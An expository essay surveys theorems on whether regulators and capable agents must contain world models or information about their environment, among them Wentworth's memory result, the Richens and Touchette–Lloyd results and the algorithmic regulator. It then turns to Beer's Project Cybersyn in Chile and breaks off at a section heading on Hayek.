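The autopilot, the bacterium and the thermostat each have one job, and none needs much of a model to do it. Since 2021, several theorems have shown that, under stated conditions, a regulator that might have to do many different jobs must hold a good deal of information about its surroundings.

### A memory that has to serve for any problem

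In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth repairs the 1970 proof and then proves a stronger theorem about a regulator with a memory. The regulator first observes X and stores some of that information in its memory, M. It later receives Y, which determines the problem it has to solve, and acts using only M and Y. Storing information uses resources, so M should hold as little as possible without making the decisions worse.

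Suppose the hunter glimpses a bird in the mist and must decide later, from memory. If the only possible decision is which shot to fire, the hunter can forget whether the odds of s2 against s3 were 70 to 30 or 90 to 10, because r1 is the best shot either way. But suppose a friend may instead offer a choice of two tickets, one that wins if the bird's flight was s2 and a lottery ticket with an 80 per cent chance of winning. The hunter should take the lottery ticket if the odds were 70 to 30 and the ticket on the bird if they were 90 to 10, so the hunter now has to remember which they were. If the lottery ticket's chance of winning could be any percentage, the hunter has to remember the exact odds.

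Limiting memory, by contrast, favors dropping distinctions that don't affect decisions. If a glimpse and a rustle of wings both leave odds of 70 to 30, the hunter's best response to every offer is the same after either, so remembering which one occurred is useless. The smallest sufficient memory therefore differs exactly when the posterior over the system's states differs, which makes it an encoding of that posterior.

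Wentworth lists four conditions for this conclusion:

1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions, as measured by expected utility.
2. Information arrives in more than one stage, and the regulator has to keep the earlier part until it decides.
3. Keeping information is costly, so the regulator stores the minimum that still allows the best decisions.
4. The later information can pose many different problems. For any two different posteriors, at least one of these problems has a different best answer.

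Without the third condition, a hunter with unlimited memory could store the whole misty scene and work out the odds only when the friend made an offer. The fourth condition is also demanding. If the 80 per cent ticket were the only possible offer, the hunter would need only one bit of memory, to record whether the chance of s2 was above or below 80 per cent. The memory records how things probably stand, not what actions would do. The hunter still has to know which shots hit which flights, but that knowledge can be part of the decision rule, and the theorem does not specify its form.

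Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a related result for regulators that, like real ones, make imperfect decisions. Suppose two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, each of which would win 90 per cent of the time. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories must bet the same way after both, so on average it wins half its bets, 44 per cent fewer than it could. Any agent that does better must have a memory that distinguishes the two histories. Nayebi stresses that this kind of argument cannot show that an agent must remember a distinction its tasks never test.

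### An agent that can pursue many goals

Wentworth's regulator acts once, at the end. Richens and colleagues studied agents that act repeatedly, and asked whether an outsider could use only such an agent's behaviour to work out how its environment responds to actions.

Richens and colleagues describe the environment as a controlled Markov process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of at least two actions, and a probability P_ss′(a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and they never change. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. They define a world model as an approximation of these probabilities with a known limit on the error, which makes it a model in the predictive sense.

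The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these sub-goals, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals it contains. Goals can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes a series of actions that each have to produce the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault.

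An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60 per cent of the time and δ is 0.5, this agent must achieve it at least 30 per cent of the time. The definition does not depend on how the agent was built or trained, though the theorem assumes that the agent's policy is deterministic.

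### How either-or choices reveal probabilities

Suppose a robot can press the reset button on a stalled machine, and each press restarts the machine with probability 0.7. An outsider does not know this probability but can give the robot goals. One such goal is to either raise the left arm now and then have at most k of the next ten presses succeed, or raise the right arm now and then have more than k succeed. After a successful press, the robot must make the machine stall again before the next attempt. It can always do so, because it can reach any state from any other and has no deadline.

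Once the robot has raised an arm, nothing it does can improve its chances, so the first move shows which alternative it is pursuing. The best first move depends on k:

| k | Chance that at most k succeed | Chance that more than k succeed | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right arm |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right arm |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left arm |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left arm |

The outsider increases k step by step and notes when the robot first raises its left arm. For a perfect robot this happens at k = 7, the median number of successes. The algorithm in the paper subtracts a half from this k and divides by the number of presses, which gives an estimate of 6.5/10 = 0.65.

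A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may pick the worse alternative, but only when that alternative is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. This is true at k = 6 and k = 7 but not at k = 5 or k = 8. Its first choice of the left arm therefore comes at k = 6, 7 or 8, so even a robot this unreliable lets us estimate roughly how well the button works, at 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

Ten presses make a goal of depth 21, which consists of the first move and two sub-goals for each press. Richens and colleagues prove that, for an agent with failure rate δ on goals up to depth n, the estimate P̂ of any transition probability P satisfies

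|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with P = 0.5, the formula gives these limits:

| Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The first limit is useless, since guessing 0.5 for every probability would never be wrong by more than 0.5. At depth 101, which allows fifty attempts, the limit is useful even if the agent succeeds only half as often as it could. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, the limit doesn't fall to 0.07 until the goals reach depth 1,001.

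The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001 and a perfect agent handles goals up to depth 101, the error can be 0.0045, more than four times the probability. An agent could therefore meet the definition of competence even if its behaviour fit an accident happening once in two hundred tries instead of once in a thousand.

The outsider recovers the whole table of probabilities by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state. The method uses only the agent's choices, so it would work on an AI system whose developer kept its internals secret. The proof needs the agent to be competent only at this family of either-or goals, not at every goal of depth n.

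### Narrow and broad competence

Richens and colleagues also prove that the conclusion fails for agents whose goals are all immediate, meaning that the agent must reach the desired state in its next step. Suppose the machine has a red button that works 90 per cent of the time and a green one that works 80 per cent of the time. A robot that always presses red is optimal, but it would also be optimal if the figures were 20 and 10 per cent. The formal proof uses an extreme case, in which every action has exactly the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices cannot rule out any value for any one probability. In the button example, an optimal agent's choices still show that red is at least as good as green, but this ranking does not limit the value of either probability.

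Conant and Ashby's regulator acts once and gets its outcome right away, so it is close to this immediate case. Nayebi makes the same connection and uses it to explain why a constant policy can satisfy the 1970 theorem.

The theorem does not cover a household thermostat, which acts repeatedly but has only one goal and cannot take another as an input. It also does not cover Brooks's robot Herbert, which could only fetch soda cans. Richens and colleagues present their result as an answer to Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model. They conclude that any agent trained to handle a wide range of long tasks must learn a model, whatever the training method.

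Feedback works when an agent can correct a mistake after seeing it, but the either-or goals prevent this. The robot has to raise an arm before it first presses the button, and it can't change sides later, even though it can watch all ten presses. Many ordinary tasks do allow correction. A repairer who finds that a part is rusted solid can give up and call an engineer, so the decision to try the repair first is weaker evidence of how likely the repairer thought it was to work. How much of a model an agent needs to be good at many tasks therefore depends on how many of those tasks require it to commit in advance.

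### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, using simpler goals than in the proof, each a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the reset button works 70 per cent of the time, ten successes in a row have a 2.8 per cent chance. Two failures in a row are more likely (9 per cent), but three are slightly less likely (2.7 per cent). The robot therefore switches from aiming for failures to aiming for successes when the required run of failures reaches three. Solving P¹⁰ = (1 − P)^2.5, where P is the button's chance of working and 2.5 is halfway between two and three, gives an estimate of 0.72.

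The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents at each level of experience. All of them failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's assumption and the formula's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still worked, with an average error of 0.171 for the least experienced agents with goals of depth 10, and 0.031 for the most experienced with goals of depth 200 or more.

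Experience mattered more than depth. For agents with only 500 steps of experience, raising the depth from 10 to 600 cut the error only from 0.171 to 0.155, probably because longer goals cannot reveal knowledge that an agent does not have. Nayebi later proved a version of the theorem that fits this pattern. It allows agents to choose at random and requires only that their average shortfall over the test goals be low. The upper bound on the average error then has two main terms. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the other is proportional to the average shortfall and does not shrink as the goals get longer.

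The experiment is weaker evidence for the paper's larger claim. Every agent in it learned an explicit model and used that model to plan, so the results show that an outsider can recover an existing model from an agent's behaviour. The experiment did not test whether an agent built without a model would develop one.

### Adapting to changed surroundings

In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) kept the goal fixed and varied the environment. Their example is a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients, and has to sort them well from the first day.

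Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. A change in the surroundings is an intervention that sets or alters a variable from outside, or a random mixture of such interventions. If an agent makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions determine the whole network of variables that affect how well it does. This is true of almost all decision tasks, except those with finely tuned probabilities. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best, the probabilities recovered from them are wrong by a roughly proportional amount, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after any such change.

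The method is again to find the point at which a decision flips. Suppose 20 per cent of patients have an infection, and a doctor who can see no symptoms has to call each patient infected or healthy. The doctor will say "healthy". Now suppose an outbreak infects a share m of all patients at random, so that the infected share becomes m + 0.2(1 − m). The doctor should switch to "infected" when this reaches one half, at m = 0.375. An outsider who sees the doctor switch there can calculate that the original share was 20 per cent.

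Interventions also reveal the direction of causes. If a drug that lowers fever does not change a good doctor's answers about infection, then fever does not cause infection. Records of who had a fever and who had an infection could not show this, because the same correlations could arise whether fever causes infection or infection causes fever.

Richens and Everitt suggest that their result is "a more precise, causal good regulator theorem". It is more precise than the original, but in one respect it is further from regulation. The proof covers only decisions that affect the outcome directly, without first changing the environment, so it applies to a doctor who sorts patients but not to one who treats them. This excludes thermostats, autopilots and central banks. They think the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs and expect that someone can remove it. The result also requires the agent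 to cope with interventions on every relevant variable, which is very demanding.

Adapting to new surroundings requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals, the case the 2025 theorem covers. Richens and colleagues point out that the transition probabilities do not show which of two simultaneous variables, such as fever and infection, causes the other. Nayebi adds that even perfect knowledge of what actions do leaves some causal questions open. Suppose half of patients recover if they take a drug, and half recover if they don't. The drug might make no difference to anyone, or it might save half the patients and harm the other half. Both possibilities give the same probabilities of recovery, so an agent's success does not show that it knows which is true.

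### Randomness and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumed that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the state. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

The result is weaker if the agent can choose at random. Its failure rate must then be below 0.5, because an agent that tossed a fair coin to decide which arm to raise would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and we could learn nothing from its choices. The largest possible error also rises, from 0.08 to 0.14 for P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.25 and fifty attempts. Cifuentes shows that an agent without randomness needs to be competent only at goals with two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a run of failures, and that the error then shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

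Surprisingly, the result about hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the test goals require so little skill. After raising an arm, a blindfolded robot can wander around pressing things at random, and sooner or later it will have made its ten attempts. Only the first move requires knowledge. The goals are about what really happens, so the robot could achieve one without ever finding out. Cifuentes notes that if the goals were about what the agent observes, an agent to which all states looked alike could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. Wandering at random is a good strategy only because there is no deadline, and Cifuentes says that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

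Nayebi's approach to hidden states avoids the first of these difficulties by using goals about future observations, such as whether a light will be green after two presses. Simple bets on such events cannot recover the probabilities, because an agent bets on green whether its chance is 60 or 90 per cent. As in the hunter's case, the remedy is to offer a choice between the bet and a lottery ticket with known odds. If an agent always chooses correctly when offered K tickets with evenly spaced odds, the typical error in the recovered probabilities is at most 1/(2K), or 0.05 with ten tickets.

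### Whether the agent uses the model

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses that model to plan. Someone could write the best first move for each of the reset-button goals in a notebook. The notebook would contain only a list of arms to raise, but an outsider could work out from it that the button succeeds about 70 per cent of the time.

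Such a notebook need not be very large. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transitions, and testing each one with fifty attempts takes about 50 goals, so 100,000 entries would cover the first moves for the whole test. However, a competent agent is defined as one that can handle every goal up to depth n, and by Cifuentes's count of goals with two alternatives, there are more than 10⁶⁰ even at depth 1. No physical table could list an answer to each, so a real agent that was competent at all of them would have to work out its answers from something much smaller. The obvious candidate is a model with a planning method. This is a good reason to expect the agent to use a model, but it depends on limited memory, which is one of Wentworth's four conditions and is not an assumption of the 2025 theorem.

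Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that some people would say a policy implicitly contains a world model. Zhu treats learning to act and learning to model the world as distinct but closely related abilities, and holds that a policy can capture how the environment behaves without an explicit model. The 2025 theorem guarantees only an implicit model of this kind.

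To find out whether an agent uses its model, researchers have to look inside it, with causal tests like the one Li and colleagues proposed. The theorem gives them a reason to look, because a neural network's activity determines its policy, so any information in the policy must also be in the activity. Looking inside can also find models that the behavioural method misses. An agent that knows its environment well but plans badly would make poor choices, and anyone judging it by those choices would underestimate what it knew.

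### Competence in pieces

In the main published criticism, *World Models in Pieces* (2026), Lu, Wu and colleagues object to the assumption that one failure rate applies to every goal. They prove that if a suboptimal agent chooses its actions deterministically, using only its goal and the present state, then for any rate below 1 there are goals deep enough that the agent's failure rate exceeds it.

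Suppose an agent is 1 per cent less likely than the best possible agent to complete each sub-goal, and these shortfalls multiply. At depth 100 its chance of success is 37 per cent of the best possible, and at depth 500 it is 0.7 per cent. For P = 0.5, the limit that the 2025 formula guarantees on the error is lowest at about depth 100, where it is 0.12, and rises to 0.39 by depth 500. So although the formula guarantees any desired accuracy for large enough n, an agent with even small flaws may never reach the depths required. The formula may overstate the error for such an agent, since mistakes in carrying out a plan need not affect the agent's first move, and the method did work on the flawed agents in the 2025 experiment.

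Lu and colleagues also argue that an agent can succeed at its tasks with a completely wrong model of anything those tasks do not involve. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone. When the failure rate on those goals is small, their limit on the error is much tighter than the earlier formula's. At n = 100 in one of their experiments, it was 0.67 percentage points instead of 5.31. But with a failure rate of 0.4 and P = 0.5, their limit is above 0.5 at any depth, so it guarantees nothing.

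They tried the method in a maze with 625 positions. When they put a key and a door at places where the agent had passed the test, it reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at places where it had failed, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. As in the 2025 experiment, the agent planned with an explicit model that it had learned from experience. The examiner must also already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it, so the test can be used to check an agent's knowledge, but not to discover facts that only the agent knows.

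Without such a check, an outsider who assumes that an agent is competent can recover a false model of the environment from its behaviour. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, someone can construct a false model in which the same behaviour would count as competent.

This criticism narrows the 2025 theorem without refuting it. An agent that reliably achieves long goals that depend on a particular transition must encode roughly how likely that transition is, but success at goals that don't depend on the transition is no evidence that the agent encodes this.

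### Worlds that change or cannot be reset

The assumptions about the environment matter as much as those about the agent. The reset-button test works because every press has the same chance of success. If the button wore out with use, the robot's choice would still show how many successes to expect in ten presses, but not the chance of success on any particular press.

Nayebi's results partly cover this kind of change. Suppose the environment switches between two regimes, such as a new button and a worn one, and the right bet in one is clearly wrong in the other. An agent that does well in both must track in memory which regime it is in, even when its latest observation is the same in both. But this holds only for regimes included in the tasks used to evaluate the agent, so it guarantees nothing about unseen regimes.

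The agent must also be able to return to any state and try again, so the theorem does not apply to actions that cannot be undone. A robot that might permanently wreck the machine, for example, cannot make fifty attempts. The outsider can list the states in advance and set a goal for each transition because the environment is finite and its states are known, but most real environments come with no such list.

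Richens and colleagues made these simplifications to study the simplest environments in which the question makes sense, and they think more realistic ones would probably demand more of an agent. They have not proved this, and Cifuentes's example of an agent to which all states look alike shows that it depends on how one defines the goals. They also conclude that AI has limits, since no agent can be sure of doing well at long tasks in an environment whose workings nobody can feasibly learn. An agent there would have to keep learning, and could do so only as fast as it could act and see the results.

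## How much information steering requires

The world-model theorems apply to agents that are good at many goals, but most regulators have only one. A weaker claim, that steering a system requires information about it, covers these regulators too. The information need not amount to a model, and it can be measured in bits without deciding what counts as one. An observer may also be able to infer from the results alone that a regulator must have had at least a certain amount of information.

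### Blind and sighted policies

Someone who wants quiet can wear earplugs or noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs muffle every sound in the same way. They are a blind policy, meaning that the mutual information between the regulator's action and the system's state is zero. A regulator that chooses its actions by tossing a coin is also blind. Noise-cancelling headphones pick up the incoming sound with microphones and play an inverted copy that cancels it. They are a sighted policy, because their action depends on the state.

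Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, call the two kinds open-loop and closed-loop control. Let X be the system's state before the regulator acts, A the action and Y the state afterwards. They proved that

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A),

where B is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind policy could achieve from any starting distribution. If a regulator removes three bits more than B, its actions must carry at least three bits of information about the state.

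To prove this, we can group the occasions on which the regulator acts by the action it takes. Within each group the action is the same, so the regulator is in effect following a blind policy over a narrower range of states and removes at most B bits. Averaging over the groups gives H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B. The first term equals H(X) − I(X;A) by definition, and H(Y|A) is at most H(Y), because knowing the action cannot increase the average uncertainty. Substituting both gives the theorem.

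A regulator's choice among four actions can carry at most 2 bits, so the regulator can remove at most B + 2 bits. The theorem therefore includes a limit much like requisite variety.

Some regulators reach the limit. Suppose a controller can flip a random bit or leave it alone. Flipping only swaps the 0s and 1s, so a blind controller cannot reduce the entropy, and B is 0. A controller that reads the bit and flips only the 1s always leaves a 0, so it uses one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy.

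### Guessing a five-bit string

*Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, analyses a game in which a computer secretly picks one of the 32 strings of five bits, all equally likely. The player enters a string. If it matches the computer's, the output is 00000. Otherwise, the output is the computer's string. The player tries to make the entropy of the output as low as possible.

A blind player can do no better than to enter the same string every time, such as 11111. The output is then 00000 in two cases out of 32, when the computer picked 00000 and when it picked 11111. The output is never 11111, and each of the other 30 strings still has a probability of 1/32. The final entropy is

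(1/16) × 4 + (30/32) × 5 = 4.94 bits,

which is slightly below the original 5. A player who can see the first few bits copies them and enters 1s for the rest. The table shows the results, in bits except for the chance of a match.

| Bits seen | Chance of a match | Final entropy | Reduction | Least information the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
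| 2 | 1/8 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The fifth bit alone removes 2.83 bits of entropy. This doesn't violate the theorem, which limits the total reduction, not the contribution of each additional bit.

The last column is low because B is 1 in this game. A blind player who always enters 11111 merges that string with 00000 and changes nothing else. If those two strings are equally likely and no others are possible, this makes the output certain and removes 1 bit of entropy, the most this move can remove. The theorem has to allow for that starting distribution even when all 32 strings are possible, so it cannot show that a player who sees three bits has seen anything.

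An observer can get a better guarantee by changing the starting distribution. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the player who sees four bits wins every time and removes 4 bits, so the theorem guarantees 3 bits instead of 1.17.

### Why the baseline covers every starting distribution

The inequality would be false if it compared the regulator with the best blind policy from the same starting distribution, although that comparison would be simpler. *Proof Explained* shows this with a harsher version of the game, in which a wrong guess produces a random string other than 00000. Suppose the computer picks one of two known strings with equal probability. A sighted player needs one bit of information to win every time, and removes 1 bit of entropy. A blind player wins half the time and otherwise gets one of 31 strings at random, which raises the entropy from 1 bit to 3.48. One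 bit of information therefore makes a difference of 3.48 bits in the final entropy. The correct baseline in this version is 0 bits of entropy removed, which a blind player achieves when the computer's string is known in advance.

The baseline B can also be negative. Touchette and Lloyd tested the theorem on a chaotic system, a number x between 0 and 1 that changes at each step to rx(1 − x). With r near 3.78, small differences in x grow by about 50 per cent per step on average, which adds 0.59 bits of entropy per step. Their controller measured x and adjusted r slightly to hold x near 0.736. Since x spreads out at about this rate under every setting the controller used, B is about −0.59 bits, and the sensor must supply at least 0.59 bits per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. If the sensor locates x only to within an interval of width w, the controller cannot confine x to a range narrower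 than about 1.5w. In simulations of about 10,000 runs, the controller came close to this limit. It fell clearly short of the corresponding limit when the sensor's errors were normally distributed.

### Steering towards a goal

An outcome can have low entropy and still be bad, and this affects the baseline too. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and someone succeeds if they go out with an umbrella when it is raining or without one when it is dry, and fails otherwise. A person who looks out of the window and gets it right 99 per cent of the time has an outcome entropy of 0.08 bits, which is 0.92 bits less than the entropy of the weather. But a person who always stays at home fails every day, so this blind policy has an outcome entropy of 0 and removes a full bit. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the first person has at least −0.08 bits of information, which is true of anyone because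 information can't be negative. In fact, being right 99 per cent of the time requires at least 0.92 bits.

Replacing entropy with expected utility does not help if the baseline still covers every starting distribution. In the guessing game, a blind player who faces a known string can win every time, and no sighted player can do better. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis to more general, convex cost functions. Touchette and Lloyd also mentioned the option of minimizing the distance between the system's distribution and a target distribution.

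An extension from 2026 takes this last approach. For each state of the world, it compares the distribution of outcomes that the policy produces, P, with a goal distribution, G. The loss is

Σ G log₂(G/P),

averaged over the states. If the goal is certain success, this is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the chance of success in each state. Staying at home now has an infinite loss, because it never succeeds. Always carrying the umbrella does too, because it never succeeds on dry days. The best blind policy is to toss a coin for the umbrella, which succeeds half the time in either weather and has a loss of 1 bit.

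The extension shows that a policy that achieves the goal perfectly must have at least as many bits of information about the state as the best blind policy's loss, which here is 1 bit. The proof compares this policy with a blind one that takes each action just as often. On average, the two policies' choices of action differ by I(X;A) bits, measured in the same way as the loss. Their outcomes cannot differ by more than their actions do, so the blind policy's loss is at most I(X;A). Its loss is also at least that of the best blind policy.

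The baseline here uses the actual starting distribution, and a step-by-step procedure can calculate it if some action can produce each outcome the goal calls for. In the original guessing game with 00000 as the goal, a player who always wins is guaranteed to have at least 4.80 bits, which is exactly the minimum such a player needs. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem guarantees only 4. The minimum is less than 5 because any guess will do when the computer has picked 00000. For a policy that sometimes misses its goal, a correction term weakens the guarantee.

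### Information measured by program length

Entropy and mutual information require probabilities, but an observer may have only a single record of a system and not know how likely it was. *The Algorithmic Regulator* therefore measures information by the length of programs. It shows that the probability of any pair of world and regulator is at most proportional to 2^(M − Δ), where M is the number of bits shared by the world's program and the regulator's, and Δ is how many bits shorter the shortest description of the record becomes when the regulator is switched on.

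The theorem assumes that both programs are deterministic, with no outside noise, and that each extra bit of length halves a program's probability before anyone sees the evidence. It does not require linear equations or a particular regulator design.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* concludes that if Δ is large, the regulator very probably shares a lot of information with the world. An ordinary thermostat is a problem for this conclusion. Suppose the thermostat's rule takes 200 bits to write down and shortens a year's temperature record by 10,000 bits. The thermostat can therefore share at most 200 bits with the world, so the formula gives this pair of thermostat and world a probability of at most about 2^(−9,800), but thermostats like this are common.

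The difficulty is that the probability takes account of the record with the regulator on, but uses the record with it off only to calculate Δ. A world that produces a complex record when left alone must have a long program, and a description of the world and the regulator together cannot be much shorter than a description of the world alone. Every pair of world and regulator that fits both records therefore has a probability of at most about 2^(−Δ), however much their programs share. Once an observer has seen both records, only these improbable pairs remain, so their improbability no longer counts against any of them. The most probable are those whose regulator takes few extra bits to describe once the world is known, which can be because it shares a lot with the world, but also because it is simple, as a thermostat is.

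This objection does not apply to a narrower claim in the paper. If two pairs explain the same record and their programs have the same individual lengths, each extra bit shared by the two programs in one pair doubles that pair's odds relative to the other. The paper also concedes that one simple record proves little, as with the machine that prints only zeros while someone holds down a switch.

No algorithm can find the length of the shortest program for every record, so the paper suggests compressing both records with the same standard software and comparing the file sizes. This can mislead, because the software may fail to compress a record that a short program could produce.

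A regulator can have little information built into it even when its actions carry a lot of information about the system's present state. For example, noise-cancelling headphones can use a short program that plays the inverse of whatever the microphone picks up. Because the program is short, it can share only a little information with the program that generates the noise of a street, but the signal the headphones play shares a great deal with the noise itself. Program length measures the information built into the regulator, while Touchette and Lloyd's theorem concerns the information its actions carry about the present state.

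### Knowing the state and knowing what actions do

A player in the guessing game who sees all five bits could enter the opposite string each time, such as 10011 for 01100. This player's actions carry 5 bits of information about the state but never match it, so the player does worse than a blind one. The winning player has the same information but follows a rule that suits the game, in which a match turns the string into zeros. I(X;A) does not measure how well the rule fits the game. *Proof Explained* leaves open whether a similar theorem could show that a policy models how the system responds to actions.

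Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measured how much an optimal policy reveals about how its environment responds to actions. The environment has n states and m actions, and the policy maximizes a reward that depends on the state and accumulates over many steps. An observer who knows nothing about what the actions do treats every possible table of transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns which policy is optimal.

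With m actions and n states, there are mⁿ deterministic policies. Swapping the effects of two actions in one state turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore leaves only 1/mⁿ of the environments possible, which gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits. This holds for any reward that is not the same in every state.

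Richens and colleagues ran their experiments in environments with 20 states and 5 actions. An environment of that size has 1,900 independent probabilities, and the policy reveals only 46 bits, far too few to predict accurately what each action will do. The policy shows which action is best in each state, but not how likely that action is to work. The world-model theorems show how to recover the probabilities themselves, but only from agents competent at goals that depend on them.

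An observer who knows that a policy is optimal learns n log₂ m bits about the environment from it, even if the policy takes the same action in every state. The actions of such a policy reveal nothing about the present state, and the regulator that follows it may contain nothing except that one action.

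## Whether a society must be modelled to be steered

The theorems so far concern a single regulator. In a society, millions of people each see a small part of what is happening and act on it, so anyone who asks whether steering it requires a model must also ask who would hold the model. The model that matters most is the operative one, whose predictions determine the decisions taken. It may not be the best model available, since a ministry can own an excellent economic model and ignore it.

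A government might steer society using a model held in a central office, leave the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers, or do without a model and correct its mistakes as they appear.

### Beer's central model and Project Cybersyn

The British management consultant Stafford Beer applied Ashby's ideas to companies. *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (Medina, 2014), a history of his work in Chile, describes Beer's "viable system model", which has five levels and is based on the human nervous system. In a state-owned company, the individual plants form the bottom level. The second level passes production figures between the plants and up to the third, a director of operations. The fourth plans for the future, and the fifth sets the company's general direction.

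The design can be read as an answer to the law of requisite variety. A minister cannot have a response ready for everything that could go wrong in a hundred factories. In Beer's scheme, each plant dealt with its own problems, and a problem rose to the next level only if the plant had not solved it within a set time. The people at the top would therefore face far fewer disturbances than the plants, and the plants would keep most of their independence.

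Beer got the chance to try this on a national scale in Chile. By the end of 1971, Salvador Allende's socialist government had nationalized the largest mining companies and 68 other firms, and it was struggling to run them. Fernando Flores, a young engineer at the state development agency, Corfo, asked Beer for help, and together they started Project Cybersyn.

The first was a communications network. Beer could get time on only one mainframe computer, so the team connected the factories to it by telex, a system for sending typed messages over long distances. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* reports that 400 telex machines were in storage, unused. Beer described control in real time in his early reports, but each firm sent its figures once a day. This was still much faster than the existing economic statistics, which took six months to arrive.

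A statistical program called Cyberstride then looked for signs of trouble. Engineers visited the plants, drew a flow chart of each one and chose about five figures to watch, such as energy or raw material use. The program forecast each figure from its past values and flagged readings that didn't fit. Suppose a mill that usually makes 100 tonnes a day reports 80. If the next two reports are 99 and 101, the low reading was a blip. Reports of 81 and 79 suggest that output has dropped to a new level, and reports of 70 and 60 suggest that it is still falling. Cyberstride used Bayesian statistics to tell such patterns apart, and revised its forecasts as new figures came in.

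The third part, CHECO, was a simulator of the Chilean economy on which the government could try out policies before adopting them. It was the only part intended as a predictive model of the whole economy. Tests on national statistics gave disappointing results, which Beer and his colleagues blamed on the age of the data. CHECO never got beyond the experimental stage.

The best-known part was the operations room, where seven chairs stood in a circle surrounded by screens. Officials were to call up information by pressing large buttons, because Beer assumed they could not type. The team finished a prototype at the end of 1972, but the room never went into service. *Project Cybersyn* (2022), a notebook by the statistician Cosma Shalizi that draws on Medina's book about the project, points out that the screens displayed slides and were not connected to a computer. Graphic designers drew every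 chart by hand.

### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972 an association of 40,000 truck owners went on strike against the government, and shopkeepers, professional associations and others joined them. The government had about 200 trucks with loyal drivers. Flores set up an emergency centre at Corfo, where 20 telex machines ran at once and the network carried some 2,000 messages a day. Officials learned from the messages which roads were blocked, where their trucks were and which places most needed fuel and raw materials, and sent the trucks accordingly.

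Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive. Shalizi agrees that it gave the government more time and a better bargaining position. But he notes that the officials seem not to have used Cyberstride or the operations room, and that telegrams would have worked as well. The strike ended in a political compromise in which Allende brought senior military officers into his cabinet.

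Cyberstride ran, but not as Beer had designed it. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office sent each day's results straight to Corfo, without first giving the affected company's managers time to act. According to Shalizi, the results also came back too late for the program to catch problems early, so busy managers had little reason to send in their figures promptly. By May 1973 the system included just over a hundred nationalized industries, about a quarter of the total. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

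Admirers and critics of central planning both cite Cybersyn, but it is weak evidence for either side because nobody steered the Chilean economy with a predictive model of it. Cyberstride could forecast a mill's output from its past output, much as the autopilot's oscillator could forecast the next wave, but it could not predict what would happen if the ministry sent the mill more coal. The useful part of Cybersyn gave current information to people who already knew how to deploy trucks. This supports the claim that steering requires information, which is weaker than the claim that it requires a model.

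The strike also changed Flores's view of the project. He still thought Cybersyn useful, but he concluded that even a finished version could not deal with runaway inflation, a lack of foreign credit or the falling price of copper. Ashby's law suggests that a better model might not have helped, because a government that can predict a fall in the copper price perfectly but cannot offset it will still suffer its effects.

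### Hayek and the price of tin

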